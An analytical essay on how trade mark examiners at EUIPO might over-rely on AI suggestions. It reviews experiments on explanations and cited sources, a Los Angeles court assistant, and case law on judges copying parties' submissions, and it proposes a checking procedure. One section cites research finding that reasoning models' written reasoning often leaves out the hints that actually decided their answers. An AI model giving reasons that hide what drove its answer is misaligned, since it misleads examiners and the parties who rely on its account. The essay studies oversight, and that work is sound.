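None of the officials in these studies was a trade mark examiner, so any conclusion about oppositions depends on whether examiners work under similar conditions. Their workload is probably similar. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. Most of that research concerns cockpits and hospitals, but an examiner with one hour to check 60 predictions has the same reason to take shortcuts. Limited time does not always lead to deference, since the Douglas County teams had an average of 12 minutes for each report and rarely followed the score. But they used that time to discuss the report before they saw the score, and a busy examiner may skip reading the file first.

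The evidence on experience is more direct, although it comes from another field. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, compared senior staff who had made decisions before the hotline introduced its scoring tool with less experienced colleagues. The less experienced staff followed the scores more closely. The study was not an experiment, and the senior staff may have differed in other ways. Senior staff were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even after the researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case.

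EUIPO could see a similar difference between generations of examiners. Those who learned to search for analogies by hand know what a poor analogy looks like, while a new examiner may never have compared goods without seeing a prediction. If this makes new examiners more likely to defer to the tool, over-reliance could grow slowly as experienced staff leave, even if the tool stays the same.

Research on patents also suggests that experience helps. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied tools that search for prior art, the earlier publications against which an office judges whether an invention is new. They found that when the tool had incomplete information, it favoured documents with similar wording, and that people needed expertise in the field to find the most relevant ones. The study concerns search quality and does not measure how often patent examiners accept a wrong answer. A trade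 mark examiner could meet the same problem if a search for kefir returned pairs of goods that were worded similarly but differed commercially.

Accountability can make officials less likely to defer to a tool, or more likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias in earlier research. Opposition examiners have to give reasons, agree with two colleagues and expect a possible appeal, which should all help. But the effect also depends on what people expect to be blamed for. Arni and Körtner cite work by Alex Albright suggesting that judges followed bail recommendations partly to protect themselves from criticism if a defendant reoffended. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Examiners would have a similar reason to accept the tool's suggestions if they had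 to justify only their departures from them.

The last condition is the tool's accuracy, which is the main reason to be careful with the reassuring results. People rely more on a tool that they have seen, or been told, is accurate, and many of the tools that officials resisted were not especially accurate. Researchers often measure such a tool by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than guessing. In a review of six bail tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this figure ranged from 64% to 73%. The Swiss predictions were weaker than the caseworkers' own.

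A goods comparison tool might be right much more often, as the examiner who called it "more than 90% accurate" believed. Examiners would then have good reason to trust it and would rarely see it fail. Their over-reliance rate could be high even if judges and caseworkers do not defer much to weaker tools. There might still be few wrong findings, but they would be hard to detect because the examiners would have agreed with nearly all of them.

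## How supporting reasons affect the official's checking

An examiner who rarely sees a tool fail needs something in the suggestion that would reveal a mistake. The word "dissimilar" alone doesn't provide this. Supporting reasons might, because the examiner can catch a false statement about the goods or a precedent that doesn't fit. But reasons also make an answer more convincing, and a language model (AI that writes text) can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on how hard the reasons are to check.

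### Reasons that persuade

Early experiments with explanations were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would not be the best strategy. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence helped. On beer reviews, people's accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, while the AI alone reached 84%. Adding an explanation brought no significant further improvement. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

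In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think about the explanations. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

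When the AI was wrong, these prompts to think reduced acceptance of its suggested ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right one from 8% to 27%. Among people without any AI, 49% found the right ingredient for the same meals. Across all meals, the prompts did not significantly change accuracy, presumably because people also rejected more correct suggestions. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion worked no better than waiting 30 seconds for it, so an office should not assume that recording a first answer is enough to make examiners independent of the tool.

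The AI's explanations in this experiment were also of little use for finding its mistakes. The AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, but its explanations compared the flavour and carbohydrate content of possible replacements, so someone could study them carefully and still miss the error.

### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier studies had found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Wrong routes went through a wall.

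The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small ones, because people could easily solve those themselves. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information. In a small follow-up, the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. These results changed the lesson of the earlier work to say that explanations can expose errors if they make checking take much less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

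A simplified version of the argument shows why people have less reason to check a more accurate tool. Let q be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, B the effort a person would spend to avoid one mistake, and c the effort of a check that always catches it. Checking is worthwhile if c < qB. Suppose an examiner would spend 30 minutes to avoid one wrong finding. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a check is worth up to three minutes. If it is wrong 3% of the time, a check is worth up to 54 seconds. An examiner who needs three minutes to check each suggestion would therefore have little reason to do so with the more accurate tool.

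The losing party would probably care much more about avoiding a mistake than the examiner does. An office can narrow that gap by rewarding correct findings. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The office can also make checking easier. If a draft states that the opponent's evidence shows kefir and jam coming from the same producer, and links to the page, the examiner can check this in seconds. A conclusion such as "Overall, the goods are similar to a low degree" has no page to link to, so the examiner has to weigh the factors again, which is the task the tool was supposed to shorten.

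Information can improve decisions without helping anyone verify a particular answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this point against Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had argued that explanations must be verifiable to improve decisions. For example, a general summary of a tool's accuracy can show people when to rely on their own knowledge instead. This is right in theory, and an examiner would benefit from knowing that predictions are poor for new kinds of software. But people have to act on such information, which takes more effort than following a link to the relevant page, and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make participants any more selective.

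### Explanations with sources

Language models write longer and more fluent explanations than those in the early experiments. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no style factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages the accuracy they reported for Theta's right and wrong answers.

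| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Acceptance of wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so comparing the rows is more useful than looking at the rates themselves. An explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, whereas sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who had both still accepted 77% of wrong answers, almost the same as people who saw only the answer.

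The best format also depends on the tool's accuracy. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to its answers in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 74% with both explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone. An office that looked only at overall accuracy would then choose to provide both, even though people accepted more of the wrong answers in that format.

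Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the answer they were given was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they did not. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful, and they still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of these cases. A link makes checking possible, but the reader still has to find the relevant fact and recognise that it contradicts the answer.

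People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave figures of 213 million out of about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers had not assigned contradictions at random, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

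In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the AI's answer. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. All but three opened at least some evidence. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts, and written explanations did not significantly change this rate. However, only 55–57% of people in the groups that received explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% in the group without them.

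This result qualifies, but does not refute, the older finding that explanations increase over-reliance. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants who had doubts could also choose "do more research", while Kim and colleagues' participants had to give an answer, as an examiner eventually must. The drop in reading is perhaps more worrying for an office, because an examiner given a good summary of five precedents could end up relying on its account of them.

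### The Los Angeles default judgments

None of these participants was deciding a legal dispute. The closest evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026). A court gives default judgment when the defendant does not respond to a claim. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually nobody to point out defects. Court attorneys there review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. They have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements, and the average file is about 55 pages long.

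The researchers first audited 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won default judgments. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment. Three law students assessed each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer for each requirement. The students disagreed often enough that some of these answers may be wrong.

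The team then built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, software retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model picks out quotations and tables. The software looks for these in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on its original page. Checking quotations against the file keeps invented ones out of the explanation, but the model can still choose the wrong quotation or miss a more important one.

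In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took 26% less time. The table shows the five requirements for which the test cases contained defects.

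| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Last payment date is proved and the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
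| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The first three requirements involve searching many pages for a specific fact, which a reviewer can confirm quickly once someone has found it. Tracing ownership of the debt takes more reasoning, and the gains there were smaller in absolute terms and not statistically significant. This fits the argument about the effort checking takes.

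When the assistant was wrong, reviewers corrected it more than half the time. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance only if an assisted reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation and an unassisted reviewer got the same requirement right. This definition excludes mistakes that people would probably have made without the assistant. They found only a few cases of over-reliance per requirement, but found them across requirements. The benefits of following correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

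"Most mistakes" is a modest standard for a court, since it means only that the over-reliance rate was below 50%. The reported detection rates are also less impressive than the reductions in errors. Of the 65 defects under the first three requirements in the table, reviewers with the assistant found about 55 and those without it about 53. Assisted reviewers were more accurate mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. For debtors' addresses, they found one defect fewer than unassisted reviewers, and for ownership of the debt, both groups missed half of the six defects. The exception was whether the amounts matched, where assisted reviewers found 17 of 18 defects and unassisted reviewers found 11.

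False alarms matter too, because they delay valid claims. But a debtor who never responded depends on the court to notice a defect, just as an opponent depends on the examiner to notice that a prediction of "dissimilar" is wrong. An office that tested a tool only by average accuracy could miss that its staff were no better at finding such mistakes.

The experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed, because no group received the same recommendations without them. The gains might have come mostly from the assistant's accuracy, which was 87–98% depending on the requirement. The participants also used it for only one session, and reviewers may check less after months of seeing mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could show whether this happens. Still, the experiment gives better evidence for cited recommendations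 in legal work than the trivia and maze studies do.

### Mistakes that leave nothing to check

Citations help least when a tool has left something out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An invented case or a misquotation is in the text, so a reader can check it against the source. Nothing in the text shows that a precedent is missing, and Williams argues that a reader can discover the gap only by repeating the research that the tool was supposed to save.

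Williams's point is a little too strong for a dispute with two active parties. If the opponent has cited a decision that found kefir similar to fruit preserves, the examiner can notice that a draft omits it by checking the draft against the opponent's submissions. A second search with different terms may also find the decision, with less work than redoing the whole comparison. Williams's point applies fully when the parties have also missed the precedent, or when one of them has said nothing about the goods.

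Some errors of commission are also harder to find than others. Williams reports a test of AI systems that check legal citations, in which the most sensitive system found 83% of errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably detected citations to cases that did not exist, but not citations that misrepresented what a real case said. Software can therefore take over the easiest check, whether a cited decision exists, but a person still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument.

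Williams notes that when checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer can refuse the task, do without the tool, use it only for parts that can be verified, redo the work, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. An opposition examiner cannot refuse a case just because the goods are difficult. The most attractive option is to use the tool only for verifiable parts, particularly if those parts are factual and the examiner still does the weighing.

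### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

Even reasons that pass the official's check may not describe how the tool reached its answer. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is correct and need not reflect the process that produced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, the hint appeared in the written reasoning in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

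A drafting tool for oppositions could easily have the same problem. Suppose one program predicts "dissimilar" from past decisions, and a language model then writes a paragraph justifying that result by pointing to different producers and purposes. The prediction may have depended on an old case that failed for lack of evidence. The language model would not have this information and would be justifying a result that another program had reached.

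A lawyer might reply that this doesn't matter, because legal reasons justify a decision and don't have to describe what caused it. Judges sometimes sense the right result before they can explain it, and nobody checks whether their written reasons describe how they reached it. If kefir and jam have different producers, purposes and ingredients, and these facts justify the finding, it is still justified even if a program first suggested it for a bad reason. The duty to state reasons also concerns what supports the decision.

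This reply works well when the stated reasons are enough to establish the conclusion. If a debt claim had to be filed within four years of the last payment and the file proves that five years had passed, the claim is too late regardless of how the software found the date. A finding about similarity rarely follows so strictly from the reasons given for it. Kefir and jam differ in their ingredients, but people may eat both at breakfast and buy both in the same shop. A capable writer could truthfully emphasise either set of facts.

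A persuasive paragraph is weak evidence that the finding it supports is right. Bansal and colleagues wrote supporting arguments even for the wrong answers to their logic questions. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and produces a convincing paragraph for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing paragraph, the examiner should put the chance that the answer is right at 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.09), or about 90.5%, which is only half a percentage point higher than before. The paragraph could still help the examiner think about the goods, but the examiner would be mistaken to treat its quality as confirmation.

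The comparison with judges is also imperfect. A judge who relies on two products having different producers can be expected to take that fact seriously in the next case, but a model whose paragraph cites it might make the same prediction if the producers were identical. EUIPO could test this by changing the stated fact and running the tool again. If the answer did not change, the fact might still be a good legal reason, but it would not help the office predict when the tool will fail.

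So the reply holds for an individual decision as long as the examiner has judged the reasons and found them sufficient. It does not justify trusting a tool because its reasons sound right, or using those reasons to find the cause of its mistakes. The assistant in Los Angeles partly avoids the problem by selecting passages before it makes a recommendation. This doesn't prove which passage determined the recommendation, but it means the model didn't choose the passages afterwards to justify it.

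### Precedents, predictions and drafts

Retrieved precedents are the easiest output of EUIPO's tools to check. An examiner can open a decision and see in a minute or so whether it compared yoghurt with preserved fruits and what it found. Deciding whether yoghurt is close enough to kefir for the precedent to apply takes longer, and a highlighted passage helps only if it includes the facts that determined the earlier decision. If the passage omits that the opponent failed to submit evidence, the examiner may check the quotation, find it accurate and still draw the wrong analogy. The search results should therefore open the decision at the relevant reasoning and make the rest easy to read. A summary in place of the decision would save time but probably reduce reading, as it did in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

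An examiner given only a similarity prediction has to make the whole comparison to check it. Showing the neighbouring pairs behind the prediction would help, as long as they are the ones the software used and not ones selected to agree with the result. The tool could also give separate answers on producers, purpose and distribution channels, with a source for each. The examiner could then quickly reject a false statement about who makes the goods, and would weigh the factors themselves. A percentage such as "92% dissimilar" would be a poor substitute for this information unless EUIPO had tested whether predictions with that score are right 92% of the time.

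A full draft contains the most material to check and may discourage checking the most. If it makes 30 factual statements with links and each takes 20 seconds to verify, the examiner needs ten minutes to verify them all. The examiner still has to check the choice of precedents, the overall assessment and whether the draft omits any arguments, and mistakes there are harder to see. A drafting tool that polished its text could also remove the kind of contradictions that made people suspicious in Kim and colleagues' experiment, without correcting the wrong finding.

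A draft could make the disputed judgement easier to find by setting out the best case for the opposite result. Bansal and colleagues showed explanations for the two most likely answers and found no significant improvement in overall accuracy, so this approach is unproven. In an opposition, however, the parties have usually supplied the opposing case already. A draft that quoted the losing party's main argument about the goods, with a link to the page it came from, would let the examiner quickly check whether the next paragraph answers it.

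## How to check a suggestion and write the decision

A draft that quotes the losing party's argument is easier to check, but it may still shape the examiner's view if the examiner reads it before the file. The nine-step procedure below therefore has the examiner read the file first. It is a proposal that EUIPO has not adopted. Some steps follow from legal duties, some from experiments and some only from judgement.

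In an invented example, a dairy owns the EU word mark VELMORA for kefir and opposes an application to register VELMORRA for jam. It argues that people eat both products at breakfast and buy both in supermarkets, but it submits no evidence about who makes them. The applicant replies that dairies don't make jam. The AI tool suggests "similar to a low degree" and cites a nine-year-old decision that found milk products and cooked fruits similar to that degree. The opponent in that case, unlike the dairy here, had submitted catalogues from 14 dairies that sold stewed fruit under the same brands as their yoghurt.

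| Step | Rests mainly on | Minutes (invented) | Sign in the decision if the examiner skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the parties' submissions | Law | 20 | An argument goes unanswered |
| 2. Note a provisional view | Experiments | 2 | None |
| 3. Open the suggestion | Judgement | 1 | Perhaps an unexplained departure from past practice |
| 4. Verify each cited precedent | Law | 6 | A citation that does not support the point |
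| 5. List how the precedent differs | Judgement | 4 | "The same applies here", without an explanation |
| 6. Decide | Law | 5 | Reasons that would fit more than one result |
| 7. Write the reasons | Law | 20 | Statements that would fit almost any two foods |
| 8. Discuss them with the other members | Judgement | 15 | None, since three names appear anyway |
| 9. Record what the tool contributed | Judgement | 2 | None |

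### Reading the file first

The examiner has to read the submissions because an opposition decision may rest only on what the parties have put forward and on well-known facts. Someone who hasn't read them cannot tell that the VELMORA file lacks evidence about producers. Reading the submissions and writing the decision take the most time, and the reading can take hours if the applicant has asked the opponent to prove it used its mark.

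An AI summary could shorten the reading, but the European Research Council (ERC), an EU body that funds scientific research, forbids the outside experts who assess grant proposals from using one to avoid reading a proposal in full. The rule, set out in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), applies even if the software runs on the expert's own computer. The ERC's reason is that an expert who reads only the summary cannot evaluate the work as the applicant described it. A summary of the VELMORA submissions might state that the opponent "claims the goods share producers and outlets", which would hide both the missing evidence and the fact that the opponent never made the claim about producers. A summary is less risky if the examiner has already read the file and uses the summary only as an index.

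The provisional view can be two lines long: "Different producers as far as the file shows, different nature, not in competition. Dissimilar, unless there is evidence that dairies commonly sell jam." No law requires such a note, and the argument for writing one comes from experiments like the one with photographs of meals. But waiting for the AI's answer worked equally well there, so the benefit may come from the pause. The note also has a drawback, because people defend positions they have written down. Including what would change the examiner's mind may reduce that risk, but this is a judgement that nobody has tested on examiners.

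Software can make this order difficult to follow. *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?* (Best, 2026), a patent specialist's report on a European Patent Office (EPO) conference, advises applicants that a patent examiner often has a "pre-cooked" list of documents before opening the file. EUIPO could avoid this problem by hiding the suggestion until the examiner has saved a note.

### Checking the precedent

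The examiner could decide the VELMORA case without opening the suggestion, but the main reason to open it is consistency with earlier decisions. In *Agencja Wydawnicza Technopol* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the office must take account of its earlier decisions on similar applications and consider with special care whether to decide the same way. The office must still apply the law correctly, so a mistaken earlier decision does not entitle anyone to the same result. The judgment doesn't require examiners to use AI to find earlier decisions, but a tool that finds them quickly makes the duty easier to perform.

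Verifying a precedent means confirming that the decision exists, reading it to see which goods it compared, what it found and why, and checking whether a Board of Appeal later overturned it. The duties to examine a case carefully and to give adequate reasons support this step, since a reason based on a misdescribed decision does not justify the outcome. In a recent UK tax case, according to the law firm CMS, the representatives of a taxpayer named Elden cited five cases to a tribunal with AI-generated summaries that they had not properly checked. The judge found the cases irrelevant and the summaries incorrect or misleading.

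One such flaw also creates work beyond correcting it. *AI at the tax tribunal*, from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, reports that flaws in an AI-produced document lead a tax tribunal to treat the rest of it "with great caution", which means more checking. The tribunal was discussing documents from parties, but an examiner could sensibly apply the same rule to a draft. If one of five precedents does not support the draft, the examiner should read the other four in full.

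In the VELMORA case, the tool has accurately quoted a real precedent: "milk products and cooked fruits are similar to a low degree". Two paragraphs before that passage, the old decision refers to the opponent's catalogues. An examiner will probably notice this reference by reading the whole comparison of goods, but will miss it by checking only the quotation.

The examiner then lists the differences between the two cases. Milk products are a broader category than kefir, and cooked fruits are not quite the same as jam. The precedent is nine years old. The earlier opponent proved that dairies sold both kinds of product, and the current opponent did not. Since any two cases differ somehow, an examiner who dislikes a precedent can always distinguish it. The examiner therefore checks whether the earlier finding would still stand without the feature that is missing here. The change from cooked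 fruits to jam probably matters little. Without the catalogues, though, the earlier decision would have rested only on shared shops and shared mealtimes, and it did not find those sufficient.

### From the finding to the outcome

Suppose the examiner skips the list. The draft then contains a paragraph like this: "The Office has previously found milk products similar to a low degree to cooked fruits, as the same undertakings often produce both. The same applies to kefir and jam." The signs differ by one letter and the earlier mark has normal distinctiveness, so the draft finds a likelihood of confusion despite the low similarity of the goods. The application is refused. The applicant loses its mark because of catalogues that another company submitted nine years ago in a dispute that did not involve the applicant. It has never seen them and could not have answered them. As the losing side,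 it must also contribute to the opponent's costs.

The two other members might well sign this decision, because it cites a real precedent, quotes it correctly and reaches a result that seems reasonable for two nearly identical names. The only visible clue to the problem is that the decision cites no document in the file for the words "often produce both". The examiner could try to keep the finding by treating the overlap between dairies and jam makers as well known, but a fact that needed 14 catalogues to prove is unlikely to be well known. The examiner could not fairly ask the dairy for the missing evidence either, because that would be building one side's case.

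The corrected reasoning could read:

> Kefir is a fermented milk drink and jam is a fruit spread, so they differ in nature. They do not compete, and consumers can use either without the other. Supermarkets sell both, but this carries little weight because they sell most foods. Consumers do not expect two products to come from one producer just because they eat them at the same meal. The earlier decision on milk products and cooked fruits relied on proof that dairies commonly sold both under one brand. The opponent has submitted no such proof, and the practice is not well known. The goods are therefore dissimilar.

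The opposition then fails under Article 8(1)(b), and there is no need to compare the signs. This example illustrates the method and is not a forecast of what EUIPO would decide about kefir and jam. The same mistake can also favour the applicant if an old finding of dissimilarity rested only on a lack of evidence.

### Deciding, writing and discussing

The examiner should settle the finding before there is a draft, because it is easy to mistake editing a draft for agreeing with it. In 2024 the European Ombudsman proposed that the European Commission's working procedures make clear that staff overseeing AI are encouraged to depart from its suggestions in specific situations. This encouragement helps little if staff have to explain only their departures. EUIPO could instead ask for one sentence of explanation whenever the final finding differs from the examiner's own note. In the VELMORA case,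 where the examiner's note differs from the tool's suggestion, an examiner who moved from "dissimilar" to "similar to a low degree" would have to name the fact that changed their mind, and the file contains no such fact.

The examiner should read the precedent even when the note and the tool agree, because nothing then prompts a second look. The caseworkers in Douglas County never questioned a score that matched their view.

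The law requires reasons but doesn't specify who must type them. An examiner could safely leave the list of parties, the dates and the standard statement of the legal test to software. A pilot planned at the EPO for early 2026 would go a little further. According to epi Information, the AI would suggest standard formulations and "basic legal reasoning" so that examiners can concentrate on the substance. But it is not always obvious where basic reasoning ends. For example, the sentence about undertakings that "often produce both" decides the case, even though it looks like a standard formulation.

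The ERC's rule is more useful for the disputed part. Its reviewers may have a secure local tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs, provided that the text reflects their own ideas and adds no new judgements. But the ERC prefers that reviewers leave the bullet points as they are, because content matters more than presentation. An examiner who followed this approach would write the seven sentences above, perhaps roughly, and let software improve the language. This takes longer than correcting a finished draft, but the examiner would then recognise a new claim about producers as one they had not written.

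The discussion would be most useful if one of the other two members read the parties' arguments about the goods before seeing the suggestion or the draft. If that member also finds no evidence about producers, the Division has two separate readings of the file. The second reading takes 15 minutes in the example, and EUIPO could limit it to findings that decide the outcome.

The record should include the tool's version, its output, when the examiner opened it, the examiner's provisional view and any reason for changing that view. Software can log most of this automatically, and the examiner adds a sentence such as "I did not follow the precedent because it relied on catalogues, and there are none in this case." But managers could use the same records to rank examiners by how often they depart from the tool, and examiners who expect this will write cautious notes or none. EUIPO would need to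 rule out that use if it wanted examiners to keep honest records.

The tool adds five steps (2 to 5 and 9), which take 15 minutes in this example. At that rate, the 60 predictions in the earlier example would take 15 hours, so examiners need to group similar goods and reserve the full procedure for findings on which the outcome depends. Even for one pair, the tool saves time only if finding the precedent by hand would have taken more than 15 minutes.

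### When copied reasons are still the decision-maker's own

The signs in the table's last column help a losing party only if a court gives them weight. Courts began considering whether to do so long before AI drafted decisions, in cases where judges had copied from one side's lawyers. Two appeal courts dealt with such copying in May 2013 and reached broadly the same answer.

*Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge ruled for the family in a judgment of 368 paragraphs, of which 321 came almost word for word from the family's submissions, without acknowledgement. The Supreme Court of Canada called this poor practice but refused to set the judgment aside for copying. The law presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To rebut this presumption, the party attacking a judgment must show that a reasonable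 person who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments and written some conclusions himself, which showed that he had thought about the case.

The Supreme Court then considered the merits and overturned the findings of liability against every defendant except one doctor. So the judgment was the judge's own but still largely wrong. Likewise, a court can accept that an examiner's reasons are genuine without finding that kefir and jam are similar.

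The English case was more extreme. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a trading firm sued a father and son over debts on their accounts. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), almost all of the judgment in the firm's favour repeated the written submissions of the firm's barrister. The Court of Appeal found that the judge had made only simple changes, "some apparently for stylistic reasons", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. It strongly criticised the judge but dismissed the appeal because, on examination, the judgment did deal with the defendants' essential points.

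According to the New Law Journal's summary, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), the Court allowed judges to make extensive use of a party's submissions with proper acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case. A judge who does so must make clear that they have fully considered the contrary submissions and exercised their own judgement. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) describes the harm as the appearance that the judge has not really engaged with the loser's arguments. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, argues that the losing party has grounds for complaint even if the judge acknowledges the source. This is a fair criticism of the Court's emphasis on acknowledgement, since crediting the winner's barrister would do little to reassure the loser.

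A more recent British decision treated copying as part of a legal error. A tax tribunal had refused to let Medpro Healthcare appeal late, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the refusal in July 2025 by the presiding judge's casting vote. RPC's *Upper Tribunal grants taxpayers permission to bring late appeals* lists the lower tribunal's copying from the parties' written arguments among the material errors of law. The tax authority, HMRC, appealed against the Upper Tribunal's guidance on late appeals, and the Court of Appeal restored a stricter approach in January 2026 (Craggs and McKay, 2026, *Back to Square One*). Medpro is therefore better used to illustrate the principle about copying, and *Crinion* is the safer case to cite as authority for it.

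None of these judgments binds EUIPO, but the test they share suits oppositions well. An examiner who adopts a paragraph from a party, a colleague or a program can make it their own by judging it against the other side's case and showing in the decision that they did so. In the VELMORA decision, the examiner would have to answer the applicant's argument that dairies don't make jam.

Copying from an AI draft does not suggest favouritism, as copying from a party's submission can, because the program represents neither side. But the parties see and can answer each other's submissions, and neither has seen the AI draft. If the draft introduces a fact, such as what dairies sell, the decision may rest on something that neither party had a chance to dispute. Copying from the draft is also harder to detect. In both cases, the parties compared the judgment with the winner's submissions and counted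 the copied paragraphs, which a losing party cannot do with a draft it does not have.

An assistant's draft is a closer comparison, since the parties don't see that either. But the assistant has usually read the file and can explain any doubts, such as being unsure about the catalogues. A language model's explanation may not describe how it produced the draft. Assistants also make different mistakes from one another, so a weak one affects only their own cases, while an error in a shared tool can recur in every file on dairy products.

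The most important difference is that polished reasons are now much weaker evidence that someone thought about them. In 2013, a paragraph that took the loser's argument seriously was good evidence of independent thought, because it rarely came from the winner's barrister. A language model can write "the applicant argues that dairies do not make jam; however" in any draft, whether or not an examiner has considered the point. Courts can still check the reasons for errors. To show that the examiner thought about the case, a record of what they knew and did before opening the draft is therefore more useful than it was.

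### A judge who described his use of AI

The clearest example of a decision-maker giving such an account is the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published British judicial decision of its kind. The taxpayers had eleven appeals pending over about £15 million in tax and wanted HMRC to hand over more documents. In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall granted the request in part and included eight paragraphs about AI in his decision.

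McNall used AI mainly to summarise the documents before him. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. Under their guidance, British judges have a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps the data they enter secure. McNall considered the case suitable for AI use because it was a separate procedural question that he could decide on paper, without witnesses whose honesty he had to assess. He wrote that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but that doing so seemed appropriate here. He quoted Medpro on the need for "independent judgment" and stated that he alone had weighed the arguments.

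Examiners also decide oppositions mostly on paper and seldom assess anyone's honesty. But McNall's ruling settled only which documents HMRC had to look for, while a finding that kefir and jam are dissimilar can end an opposition. Summaries of five sets of written arguments are also easier to check than a prediction based on thousands of decisions.

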